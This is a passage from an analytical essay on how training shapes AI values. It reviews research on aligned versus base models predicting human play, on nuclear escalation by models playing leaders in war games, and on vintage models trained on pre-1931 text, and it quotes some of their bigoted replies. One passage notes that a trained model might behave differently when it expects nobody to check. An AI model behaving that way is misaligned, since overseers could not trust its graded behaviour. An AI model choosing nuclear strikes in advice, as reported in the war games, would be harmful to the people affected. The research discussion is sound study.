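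Designers may also have to build in exceptions. If a machine correctly inferred that the eager general enjoyed burning cities, Russell's first principle would treat his enjoyment as a reason to help him. Russell cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Russell thinks designers could reasonably make a machine give less weight to a desire for other people's suffering, which it would not learn to do from the general's conduct.

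Critics of Nay's proposal objected that a very capable AI would understand the law anyway, and that the hard part is making it care. *Help understanding preferences and evil*, an online discussion of Russell's ideas, includes the same objection. One participant expects that a badly designed AI would almost certainly learn human values, but only to plan around them while pursuing its own goals. A kidnapper, similarly, has to understand how much parents love their children.

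The objection is correct that an AI could know human values without caring about them, but whether it cares depends on how developers train it. Nay suggests using legal data to set a system's rewards and limit its actions, as well as to inform it. A model rewarded for behaving like a faithful trustee might become one. It might also learn only what its graders approve of, and behave differently when it expected nobody to check. Developers who saw only its graded answers could not tell which had happened, because either could produce the same answers.

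## Language models predicting people and playing leaders in strategic games

Training a model on what graders approve of may also make it worse at predicting what people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* with 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model and an aligned model from the same developer, and both predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games.

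In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with every round. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends a product of uncertain quality to a buyer 20 times in a row. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The researchers also used ten-round versions of two classic games. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player version of Hardin's pasture, in which the players can cooperate or betray each other. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

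The models predicted people's choices in these games rather than playing them. The researchers gave each model the rules and the game up to the point where a person had to decide, and recorded the probability it gave to each possible answer as the next word. If a model gave 0.54 to "accept" and 0.36 to "reject", they divided 0.54 by the total of 0.90 to get a forecast of a 60 per cent chance of acceptance. They then correlated each model's forecasts with what people had chosen. They excluded a comparison between two models if either put too little probability on the allowed answers, or if neither predicted people even moderately well. This removed about half of the 480 comparisons (120 pairs of models in four kinds of game), but base models also predicted better under every stricter and looser rule the researchers tried.

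The base model predicted people better in 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons. It won 75 to 4 in bargaining, 32 to 4 in persuasion, 25 to 1 in negotiation and 81 to 13 in the two classic games.

The format of the text does not appear to explain this result. Aligned models normally receive text in a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, while base models receive plain text. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both kinds of model received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, which base models don't normally receive. Rewording the task did not help the aligned models either. Across ten wordings, one of which asked for a prediction of what a human would do, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

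### Where alignment improves prediction

Aligned models predicted people better than base models did when people decided only once. On 2,416 one-shot games, with about 93,000 human decisions, the aligned model won in 57 pairs and the base model in 14. Aligned models also won 62 to 28 at predicting choices between two lotteries, a task with no opponent. The same reversal appeared within repeated bargaining games. Aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round, before the players had any history with each other, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. The aligned models' wins suggest that alignment did not simply damage their knowledge of people.

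Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts a model from what people do towards what people approve of. They cite a result that, under the usual training method, the ideal trained model gives an answer a probability proportional to π₀ × *e*^(*r*/β), where π₀ is the answer's probability under the base model, *r* is the reward raters give it, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.3 that a cheated player will retaliate and 0.7 that the player will forgive. Suppose also that raters give forgiveness a reward of 1 and retaliation 0, and that β is 0.5. Training multiplies the weight on forgiveness by *e*², about 7.4, so the probability of retaliation falls to about 5 per cent. Real people still retaliate 30 per cent of the time, mostly in later rounds, once they have something to retaliate for.

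This explanation fits the repeated games well, but the paper uses "normative" for two standards. One is what raters like, such as fairness and cooperation. The other is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing alone. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' forecasts were closer to equilibrium than the base models' (an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28), and people's choices were also fairly close to it. But the equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma played once is for both players to betray, which raters who reward cooperation would presumably rate poorly. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that one-shot games are common in textbooks and that alignment may reinforce the textbook answer. That seems to explain the one-shot results better than raters' approval does.

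The study is also limited to models whose developers publish both base and aligned versions, and the people in its repeated games were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it. Still, the advantage of base models grew with size, so it is probably not a quirk of small models. An aligned model's forecast of whether an opponent will retaliate warrants caution, because it may partly reflect the raters' view of whether people should retaliate.

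### Moral and other verdicts inside a model

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for a separate part for moral judgment in 14 fairly small models. One might expect an aligned model to contain such a part if alignment moves it towards approved conduct. Seven of the models were base models, and the other seven were versions of them that developers had tuned to follow instructions.

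The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Five people who did not know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and 227 passed. In 80 pairs the difference was moral. In 107 it concerned another norm, such as prudence (skipping a safety check), manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The other 40, which the researchers call descriptive, contrasted a better thing or situation with a worse one and did not involve anyone's conduct. The models completed each phrase with and without the word "morally" at the end.

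The researchers focused on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They first used a separate set of moral phrases to pick the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral verdicts. They then copied a head's output from one version of a pair into the model's processing of the other. If the verdict moved towards that of the first version, the head helped to produce it.

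Those ten heads were no more involved in moral judgments than in judgments about prudence or politeness. When the prompt contained "morally", they accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, they accounted for a slightly smaller share on moral pairs (0.90). Switching them off removed a fifth to a quarter of a model's preference for the better version, equally for both kinds of pair. On 400 ethical scenarios written by other researchers, it removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. The pattern held in both base and tuned models, so tuning did not appear to create a separate component for morality.

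The same heads also responded to phrases in which something good or bad merely happened to a person. Without the word "morally", they accounted for as large a share of the effect for these phrases as for judgments of conduct. This does not show that models make no distinction between facts and norms, because the study's "descriptive" phrases still require a judgment about what is good or bad, which is normative in the sense that matters for Hume's Law. Liga and colleagues found a shared pathway for evaluating things, but they did not test whether a model uses it for plain facts such as the date of a battle.

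The models do represent which standard applies. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' answer 81 to 92 per cent of the time. The researchers removed this information from one layer in eight models, and in seven of them the preference for the better version of a moral pair weakened by 2 to 11 per cent. So a model can represent launching a missile as both a moral and a strategic matter, while using much of the same internal processing to judge it by either standard. Which standard it applies may then depend heavily on the prompt.

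### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three aligned models play national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

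On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Sometimes the program replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to simulate an accident, and told only the side whose action it had changed.

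Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to unconditional withdrawal. No model used any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times (about 7 per cent of choices). Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels it often went further. Gemini was erratic and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline it won six of eight, often by escalating as time ran out. It twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action.

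### What the 95 per cent measures

News reports widely quoted a figure of 95 per cent from this study, but not always for the same thing. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear threats and displays. In the same article, Payne says that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons against military targets.

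Payne's paper gives 95 per cent both as the proportion of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling and as the proportion with tactical nuclear use. At least one side engaged in signalling in every game, and Payne writes that tactical use was "less common" than signalling. His percentages for each model show how these statements can all be true. Of the 42 sides in the 21 games, 41 reached nuclear signalling or higher, so both sides did so in 20 games, or 95 per cent. Only 32 sides reached tactical use, but that is enough for at least one side to have done so in 20 games as well.

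The second figure probably overstates how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon. It counts every action from a limited strike upwards, but two of the higher actions are only threats, one to destroy cities and one described as a final warning. Payne notes three cases of a state making such a threat without crossing into nuclear use. The figures also seem to include accidents, since they include both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Nuclear use was common in these games by any count, but "95 per cent" is most safely read as a measure of mutual signalling.

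### The conjecture about escalation in the training text

In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model each lead a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated, even when the game began without any conflict. People in similar war games tend to be more cautious. The researchers suggested that scholars of international relations mostly study how nations escalate, not how they de-escalate, and that models trained on their work may have learned a bias toward escalation, though they said this needed to be tested.

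The training text could plausibly have this effect, since a base model learns to continue a crisis as writers usually continue it. Panda and Reddie (2026) support this conjecture in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an essay in War on the Rocks. They point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that little has been written on how to end a nuclear war after a limited strike. They add that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. The training text would therefore include the threats but not the doubts. Keeping Kennedy's concession over Cuba secret skewed the public record in the same way.

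The best evidence for the conjecture in the 2024 study comes from GPT-4-Base, the only base model tested. It chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time, while the aligned GPT-4 never did. It once justified an attack by noting that many countries have nuclear weapons and adding, "We have it! Let's use it." Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief on the study, concludes that alignment matters. But a model picking at random from 27 actions would choose any given one about 4 per cent of the time, so some of those attacks may reflect confusion about the task. The aligned GPT-3.5 also did slightly worse than GPT-4-Base on Rivera and colleagues' overall escalation score in the game that began without conflict.

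### Scoring, scenarios and roles

Payne's rules give a simpler explanation for the missing concessions. After each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and the other side lost the same amount. A lead of five points won the game. Under this scoring, a concession was worse than returning to the starting positions, whatever the opponent did. The models had no access to the numbers behind the actions, but they could track the territorial balance and infer that withdrawing 50 kilometres would not improve it. A player who wanted to win had no reason to choose any of the eight concessions. The rules also gave threats against cities their full territorial effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded nuclear use.

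The scenarios pushed in the same direction. In one, allies would desert a leader who backed down. In another, the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack, and failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Several prompts thus specified whether the other side was an aggressor, which Jervis thought leaders must judge for themselves. The models also received personalities, including that of a premier with a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures.

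Responding to a related worry that the Cold War setting had primed the models, Payne points out that three models behaved very differently in the same setting. The setup therefore did not determine everything. GPT-5.2 kept choosing restraint in open-ended games even though it was losing, and Payne suspects that its alignment training taught it to avoid escalation. (Panda and Reddie reverse his hypothesis, describing it as a claim that this training makes models escalate.) But every model faced scoring that punished concessions, and comparing the models cannot show how that affected all of them.

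Models chose nuclear options much less often in a test without a winning score. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation, written by experts in international relations. In each, a model advises a state and picks one of five responses, none of which counts as correct. The eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, and it recommended no escalation in 58 per cent.

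In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country whose leaders "expect you to WIN" and whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory at no risk. Five of the models launched in most runs of every version of the game, even when their side was already winning easily.

All three tests included GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, and chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in at most 23 per cent of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios. In Payne's games, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use on one of six occasions without a deadline and on all eight with one. Its training text was the same in every test, so that text alone can't explain the different rates. Because the tests differ in many ways, it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the scoring. But a bias in the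 training text is clearly not enough to make a model escalate in every setting.

The role a model is given also affects its choices. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models identical scenarios with different countries, and seven chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often. All five runs of a prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The North Korea result is still consistent with the influence of text, because models learn how North Korea is supposed to behave only from what people have written about it.

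### Evidence that the text matters

Touchent also changed the language while keeping the rules fixed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. In a further test with the prompt always in English, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned millions of lives or moral duty, neither of which was in the prompt.

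Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries the memory of the atomic bombings into the model's reasoning. But the word "Hiroshima" appeared in Japanese only once in 8,646 samples of reasoning from all the models. French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero when it was already winning, although France has a nuclear arsenal and no such memory. When the two sides were level, however, the model launched in 90 per cent of runs in French and 17 per cent in Japanese, so Japanese had a stronger effect. Another possible explanation is that alignment training works differently in different languages. Merely telling the model to reason in English had also raised its launches from 40 to 93 per cent, so a single added instruction can matter as much as a change of language.

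Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried more directly to change what a model had read, using a small model, Mistral-7B, in a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation to the prompt lowered the average escalation score by 8 per cent. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting lowered it by 57 per cent. This suggests that instructions matter more than a little extra reading. But the summary mostly warned against provoking or confusing an adversary, and 50 words in a prompt are a poor substitute for the thousands of books and articles in a model's training data.

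Panda and Reddie mainly object that treating games between models as war games is a "category error". They argue that war games exist to study human judgment, and that a game between models provides data only about models. Shapira and colleagues' results give this some support, because aligned models predicted people worst in repeated interactions, and Payne's crises were repeated interactions. But predicting a person and playing a leader are different tasks, so the results do not directly show that aligned models play unlike people. Even if the criticism is right, Payne's findings are still evidence about how models behave, which matters if officials ask models for advice.

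### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test the conjecture properly, researchers would have to vary the training text and the game independently. They could start with three copies of one base model and give each continued pretraining, which is further training to predict the next word. One copy would be trained on histories and theories of escalation, another on an equal amount of text about negotiated endings, concessions and wars that did not happen, and the third on unrelated text. All three would then receive the same alignment training.

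Each copy would play Payne's game against the same scripted opponent. Half the games would reward territory and half would reward only the survival of both populations. The researchers would also vary whether the leader was reckless or cautious, and whether the scenario punished backing down. Three training texts and two versions of each other factor would give 24 combinations. At 100 games per combination, every copy would play 800 games, and the margin of error on the difference in nuclear use between two copies would be at most about 5 percentage points. The researchers should also repeat the training several times, since two copies can differ by chance.

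Suppose the copy that read about escalation used nuclear weapons in 45 per cent of games scored on territory and 15 per cent of games scored on survival. Suppose the copy that read about concessions did so in 40 and 10 per cent. The scoring would account for 30 points and the reading for only 5. If the figures were instead 45 and 40 per cent for the first copy, and 15 and 10 for the second, the reading would account for 30 points and the scoring for 5, and Rivera and colleagues' conjecture would look right. The effects might also depend on each other. For example, the reading might matter only when the score leaves a model free to choose.

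The later tests of 2026 used some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they involved single decisions and did not repeat Payne's tournament. Payne writes that some follow-up work is under way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so the rates for systems from early 2026 may not hold for current ones.

A cheaper first step would be to have people play Payne's game with the same scoring, prompts and deadlines. If they also refused every concession, the models' refusal would need no special explanation. If many accepted a loss of territory to avoid nuclear war, the scoring alone could not explain why no model did.

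## Models trained only on old text

Developers can also control what a model learns from by ending its training text at a chosen date. The training text of a vintage model with a 1930 cutoff covers Waterloo and the Somme but, if its developers filtered the text well, not Hiroshima. Old and later books both contain their authors' opinions as well as the events, so comparing this model with a modern one would not isolate what the events since 1930 teach.

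### Building talkie and Ranke-4B

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, then the largest vintage model they knew of (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

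Texts were not published digitally in 1930, so software had to transcribe the training text from scans, and it made many mistakes. For the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70 per cent. Levine and colleagues also trained a modern counterpart to talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computing.

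Ranke-4B is a family of smaller models from the University of Zurich, trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946 (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, *A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth of the Zurich team, uses the Munich agreement to explain the project's purpose. A historian who studies Munich cannot forget the war and the Holocaust that followed, and the paper argues that even a carefully worded prompt cannot make a modern language model forget them. The team named the models after Leopold von Ranke, who declined to judge the past, but it wants them to reproduce each period's "normative judgments" as well as its beliefs.

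Luo and colleagues followed with TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. In October 2026, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduced small models of pre-1918 Polish, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) introduced a model of Classical Chinese. Levine and colleagues had hoped to release a much larger talkie in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest vintage models.

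### Answers about race, women, war and empire

Some of talkie's answers are openly bigoted. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Talkie answered that it would not, "because I think the association would be injurious to him", and added that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. They also quote its statement that a woman "is inferior to a man intellectually".

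Polay and colleagues, doctoral students in history and computer science, argue that these are mainly the views of the white, male and elite writers who probably dominate the corpus. A casual user could easily take them for what everyone believed in 1930. The printed English record also contained other views. W. E. B. Du Bois, a Black professor at Atlanta University, had been publishing books against racial prejudice since the turn of the century.

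These answers are still anecdotes. Each is a single reply, and Polay and colleagues don't report how often talkie gives it. Their question about the professor also raised the subject of race. *Wieszcz-XIX* shows how much this can matter. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller Polish model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, and the larger one imitated a population study and invented contradictory statistics. Given "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. The paper therefore treats the responses to the first prompt as evidence only that a prompt can bring out such writing.

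The Zurich team's example about war is milder. When a user asks the 1913 version of Ranke-4B about the gravest dangers to peace, it names tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Austria and Germany, because the newspapers of 1913 were full of them. Someone could accept this forecast without knowing whether Britain ought to fight.

Writers of the period disagreed with each other about empire. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for historical models built from period texts, and one question is how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India. Macaulay was the British official whose minute of 1835 recommended teaching Indians in English. A commission of the colonial government wrote in 1882 that his advocacy "turned the scale". The Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had taken the lead themselves and had founded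 the Hindu College long before the minute. Both answers are authentic, so a model that gave only one of them as the view of the age would mislead its user.

Asking talkie the same question many times gives better evidence of whose views it reproduces. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. In one reply to a different question, talkie named James Buchanan as president and predicted that Abraham Lincoln would succeed him. When Breen asked 70 times about its profession, age and home, talkie usually described itself as a man, and surprisingly often as a Londoner. A remark about women from this model could therefore reflect views from the 1850s as easily as views from the 1920s.

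Yakura and colleagues used talkie's outputs on women's work and other moral subjects in an experiment with 240 people. They adapted 12 questions from old opinion surveys, including a 1936 Gallup question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her. Half the participants worked with talkie and half with GPT-5.5. They had to predict whether their model would classify such conduct as good, bad or neither, and why. Before and after, they rated how much people a century ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

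This is a careful measurement of how talkie affects modern readers, but it doesn't establish what people believed in 1930. The surveys are more useful for that. About four in five Americans told Gallup in 1936 that they disapproved of such a wife working, so a model that disapproved would at least match majority opinion a few years after its cutoff. But few of the questions people ask talkie have a poll to check the answers against.

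### Later text and modern judges

Some modern text usually gets through the filters. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The released version can also give some accurate details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues measured this leakage by asking several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. Answers from the chat version of talkie showed real knowledge of 53 per cent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 per cent of those after it, or about nine events out of 1,025. Even a small leak could matter for values. Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff of 1913, but one of its answers revealed knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a series that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The library's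 records gave every volume the date of the first. A book that discusses the Civil Rights Act probably also contains modern opinions about race. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their test would miss leaked social values. To find those, someone would have to draw out particular answers and judge them.

The Zurich team tries to prevent such errors by dropping documents with doubtful dates and using the latest date when a document has several possible ones. Using the latest date would probably catch the series that Luo and colleagues found, if the series' records also listed the later years. Göttlich says in an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025) that the team also checks during training that a model is learning facts from before the cutoff and not from after it.

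Talkie's later training is a bigger problem for anyone interested in its values. To turn the base model into a chat partner, Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers drawn from old reference works, including letter-writing manuals, encyclopaedias and *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859). Talkie then answered thousands of new prompts, and they trained it to give answers more like those Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better. During this stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

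During training, Claude rated how well talkie followed instructions, which Levine and colleagues admit "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, the smaller version answered in the numbered lists common among modern chatbots. Claude was not rating talkie's morals, but its ratings could still have unintentionally favoured agreeable opinions. If the chat version gives a courteous answer about women, the courtesy might come from the newspapers of the 1920s, the etiquette book of 1859 or Claude's preferences in 2026.

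*Timeo Danaos* (2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, claims to show that modern values entered talkie in this way. In two tests, the chat version of talkie judged the relationship between the Catholic Church and liberal democracy by a standard that, according to the preprint, dates from after the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s and so can't have come from older text. This evidence is weak because Al Smith, the Catholic governor of New York, argued in *The Atlantic Monthly* in 1927 that his faith was fully compatible with the separation of church and state, and talkie could have learned the idea from him or his supporters. A better test would put the same questions to the base model, which was trained without Claude.

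Luo and colleagues tried to train a chat model without modern answers. They accepted an answer only if every word in it came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This rule kept out modern vocabulary, but modern models wrote the first thousand questions and helped select the answers. They could therefore have influenced which old opinions the chat model was trained to give.

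Polay and colleagues want more modern influence on talkie's answers. They criticise its makers for adding only a filter that hides offensive replies behind a button, when other developers train their models not to produce them. The makers had said that such training would bias the model, and Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of easily available texts had already biased it. They are right about the texts, but a talkie trained to be polite about race would be even worse evidence of the views in its sources. The makers of the Polish models leave hostile output in for this reason. Polay and colleagues also propose that talkie's makers release the training data and design such models together with archivists and historians, which would help both the public and researchers.

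### How well the models represent a period

Nobody would need to train a model only on old text if modern models could imitate the past accurately, but in 2025 they did not do this well. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905–1914. A program that estimates a text's date placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt contained 20 examples of period prose. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 got the style right but was less coherent.

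They also fine-tuned (trained further) a modern model. A version trained on about 2,000 passages from the period and their continuations fooled the dating program. For a test with expert readers, they trained other versions on about 200 passages each, and these were less convincing. When the experts were shown four answers to a question, only one of them genuine, they picked the genuine one 56 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent of the time. In an earlier trial, experts found it very difficult to judge whether single answers were plausible for 1914, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric an answer had to be.

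The Chronologic benchmark, released in September 2026, takes most of its answers from historical texts instead of asking people for such judgments. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question describes the kind of writer the model should speak for, such as a Quaker periodical or an Indian historian. The researchers took most of the texts from a random sample, left out famous authors, and searched separately for books by women, a memoir by a formerly enslaved man and English books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

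One way to score a model is to check whether it gives the real answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base model did best on this measure. On questions that call for a passage in a particular writer's style, it ranked the real answer first 24.9 per cent of the time, against 13.6 per cent for its modern twin. Training on old text clearly helped, but talkie still ranked a wrong answer first about three times out of four.

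When models had to write their own answers, the order reversed. On the same kind of question, the chat version of talkie scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. GPT-6 Astra could usually match its prose to within a few years of the requested date. But the best modern models still exaggerate, filling nineteenth-century dialogue with "thee" and "thou" and making women too pious. Someone who asked GPT-6 for a Victorian view of marriage might therefore get a fluent answer that overstates how old-fashioned the Victorians were.

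Underwood and colleagues suggest using the probability scores to study manners. A researcher could take advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure the probability a model assigns to it in an American novel, a British sermon or a newspaper of 1880. They think no model is accurate enough for this yet. They also warn that published writing mostly records the experience of elites, so even a perfectly accurate score would not show what ordinary people thought.

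### What the modern twin can and cannot show

Comparing talkie with its twin avoids some of the differences that complicate a comparison with GPT-5.5, such as size and amount of training. The model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for "controlled comparisons". The makers released the twin only as a base model, so a fair comparison would use talkie's base model too.

Suppose talkie's completion of the Gallup question disapproved of the working wife and the twin's approved. The twin's corpus covers the contraceptive pill and the women who worked in factories during the Second World War, and it includes thousands of writers who thought that wives should be free to work. Talkie's corpus includes the decisions of judges who upheld laws against employing women in certain jobs, and nineteenth-century publishers printed many sermons and etiquette manuals. The two completions would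 be good evidence that published opinion had changed, but they would not show that the war or the pill had changed it, or that either opinion was right.

Ranke-4B's successive cutoffs narrow the gap between models but do not solve the problem. Training text that ends after 1918 includes the casualty figures of the First World War, but also Wilfred Owen's poems and the arguments over who was to blame. The ProgressGym project's comparisons between models of different centuries have the same problem.

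Yakura and colleagues propose continuing talkie's training towards 1950 in two versions, one with material about the Second World War and one without. Somebody would have to write much of the corpus without the war, because nearly everything published in those years mentions it. Even then, the versions would differ in the events and in what people thought about them, so researchers would need to keep the events the same to find out what the commentary contributes.

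### The same war with different commentary

Italy's invasion of Ethiopia would suit such an experiment because it began in October 1935, after talkie's cutoff, and English writers disagreed about it. Evelyn Waugh and George Steer both covered the war as correspondents and published books about it in 1936. Waugh sympathised with the Italians in *Waugh in Abyssinia*, and Steer sympathised with the Ethiopians in *Caesar in Abyssinia*.

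Researchers would first check that talkie's base model had no leaked knowledge of the war. They would then write a chronicle of perhaps a thousand short, dated statements about who attacked, what weapons they used, how many people died and what the League of Nations did. They would record that Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas without calling this a crime or a necessity. They would also collect passages of approval and condemnation from Waugh, Steer and other writers of the time, and remove any fact not in the chronicle.

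Four copies of the base model would then receive continued pretraining on the same amount of text:

| Copy | Chronicle of the war | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | approval |
| 2 | yes | condemnation |
| 3 | yes | unrelated |
| 4 | no | unrelated |

The researchers would use a factual quiz to confirm that the first three copies had learned the events equally well. They would then describe a different case, such as an invented South American republic occupying a weaker neighbour, and compare the probabilities each copy gave to "just" and "unjust" as the next word. This method requires neither a modern judge nor chat training.

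If copy 4 gave the two words equal probability, its odds on "just" would be 1 to 1. The odds might be 3 to 1 in the copy trained on approval, 1 to 3 in the copy trained on condemnation, and 4 to 5 in the copy trained on the chronicle with unrelated text. Replacing condemnation with approval would then have multiplied the odds by nine, while the events alone would have reduced them by only a fifth. If approval and condemnation produced the same odds, the commentary on one war would not have carried over to a new case, which would count against the idea that models generalise the judgments in their training text.

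A base model might also learn only that books about Ethiopia express a certain view. The researchers should therefore present the new case in several forms that don't resemble the training passages, such as a newspaper report, a private letter and a school textbook. They should also repeat each training run several times.

The results from the copy given only the bare chronicle would be the hardest to interpret. Its answers might become more hostile to conquest after training on the facts about the gas, but it could have been applying judgments about cruelty to the weak that were already common in talkie's original training text. To find out what a model can learn from events without any norms, researchers would have to train one from scratch on text that contained no judgments, and it is doubtful that anyone could write enough of it for a model to learn the language.

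The choice of facts would matter too. A chronicle that left out Italy's use of gas but included Ethiopia's slave trade, which Italy cited to justify the invasion, could be accurate in every sentence and still push a reader towards approving of the invasion. The researchers could measure this by training two more copies of the model on accurate chronicles without commentary, one with that selection of facts and one that included the gas but left out the slave trade.

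## Whether the direction of moral change shows what is right

A vintage model can at best reproduce the values of its own period. A model aligned to the ratings of people in 2026 has the same limit, and those people may be as wrong about something as most Europeans once were about slavery. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should instead learn how values have changed over the centuries and use this to anticipate later changes. They worry about value lock-in, where society stops revising its values because so many people take advice from AI systems that repeat them. Moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, has countered lock-in before, and they want AI systems to imitate it.

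### Nine centuries of text

Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022 and sorted it by century. For each of the nine centuries, they continued pretraining two sizes of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, on that century's text, producing 18 models. When asked about the relation between God and the king, the larger thirteenth-century model answered that the king must rule justly and is accountable to God. The larger twenty-first-century model answered that the relation varies with cultural and religious context.

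Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so these are not vintage models. The early material is also sparse and partly modern. Only one of the four collections, Project Gutenberg, goes back before 1473, and one sample document dated 1269 is an English translation of a Latin allegory about Saint Francis. Another modern model cleaned the documents and was instructed to put old English into modern English. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

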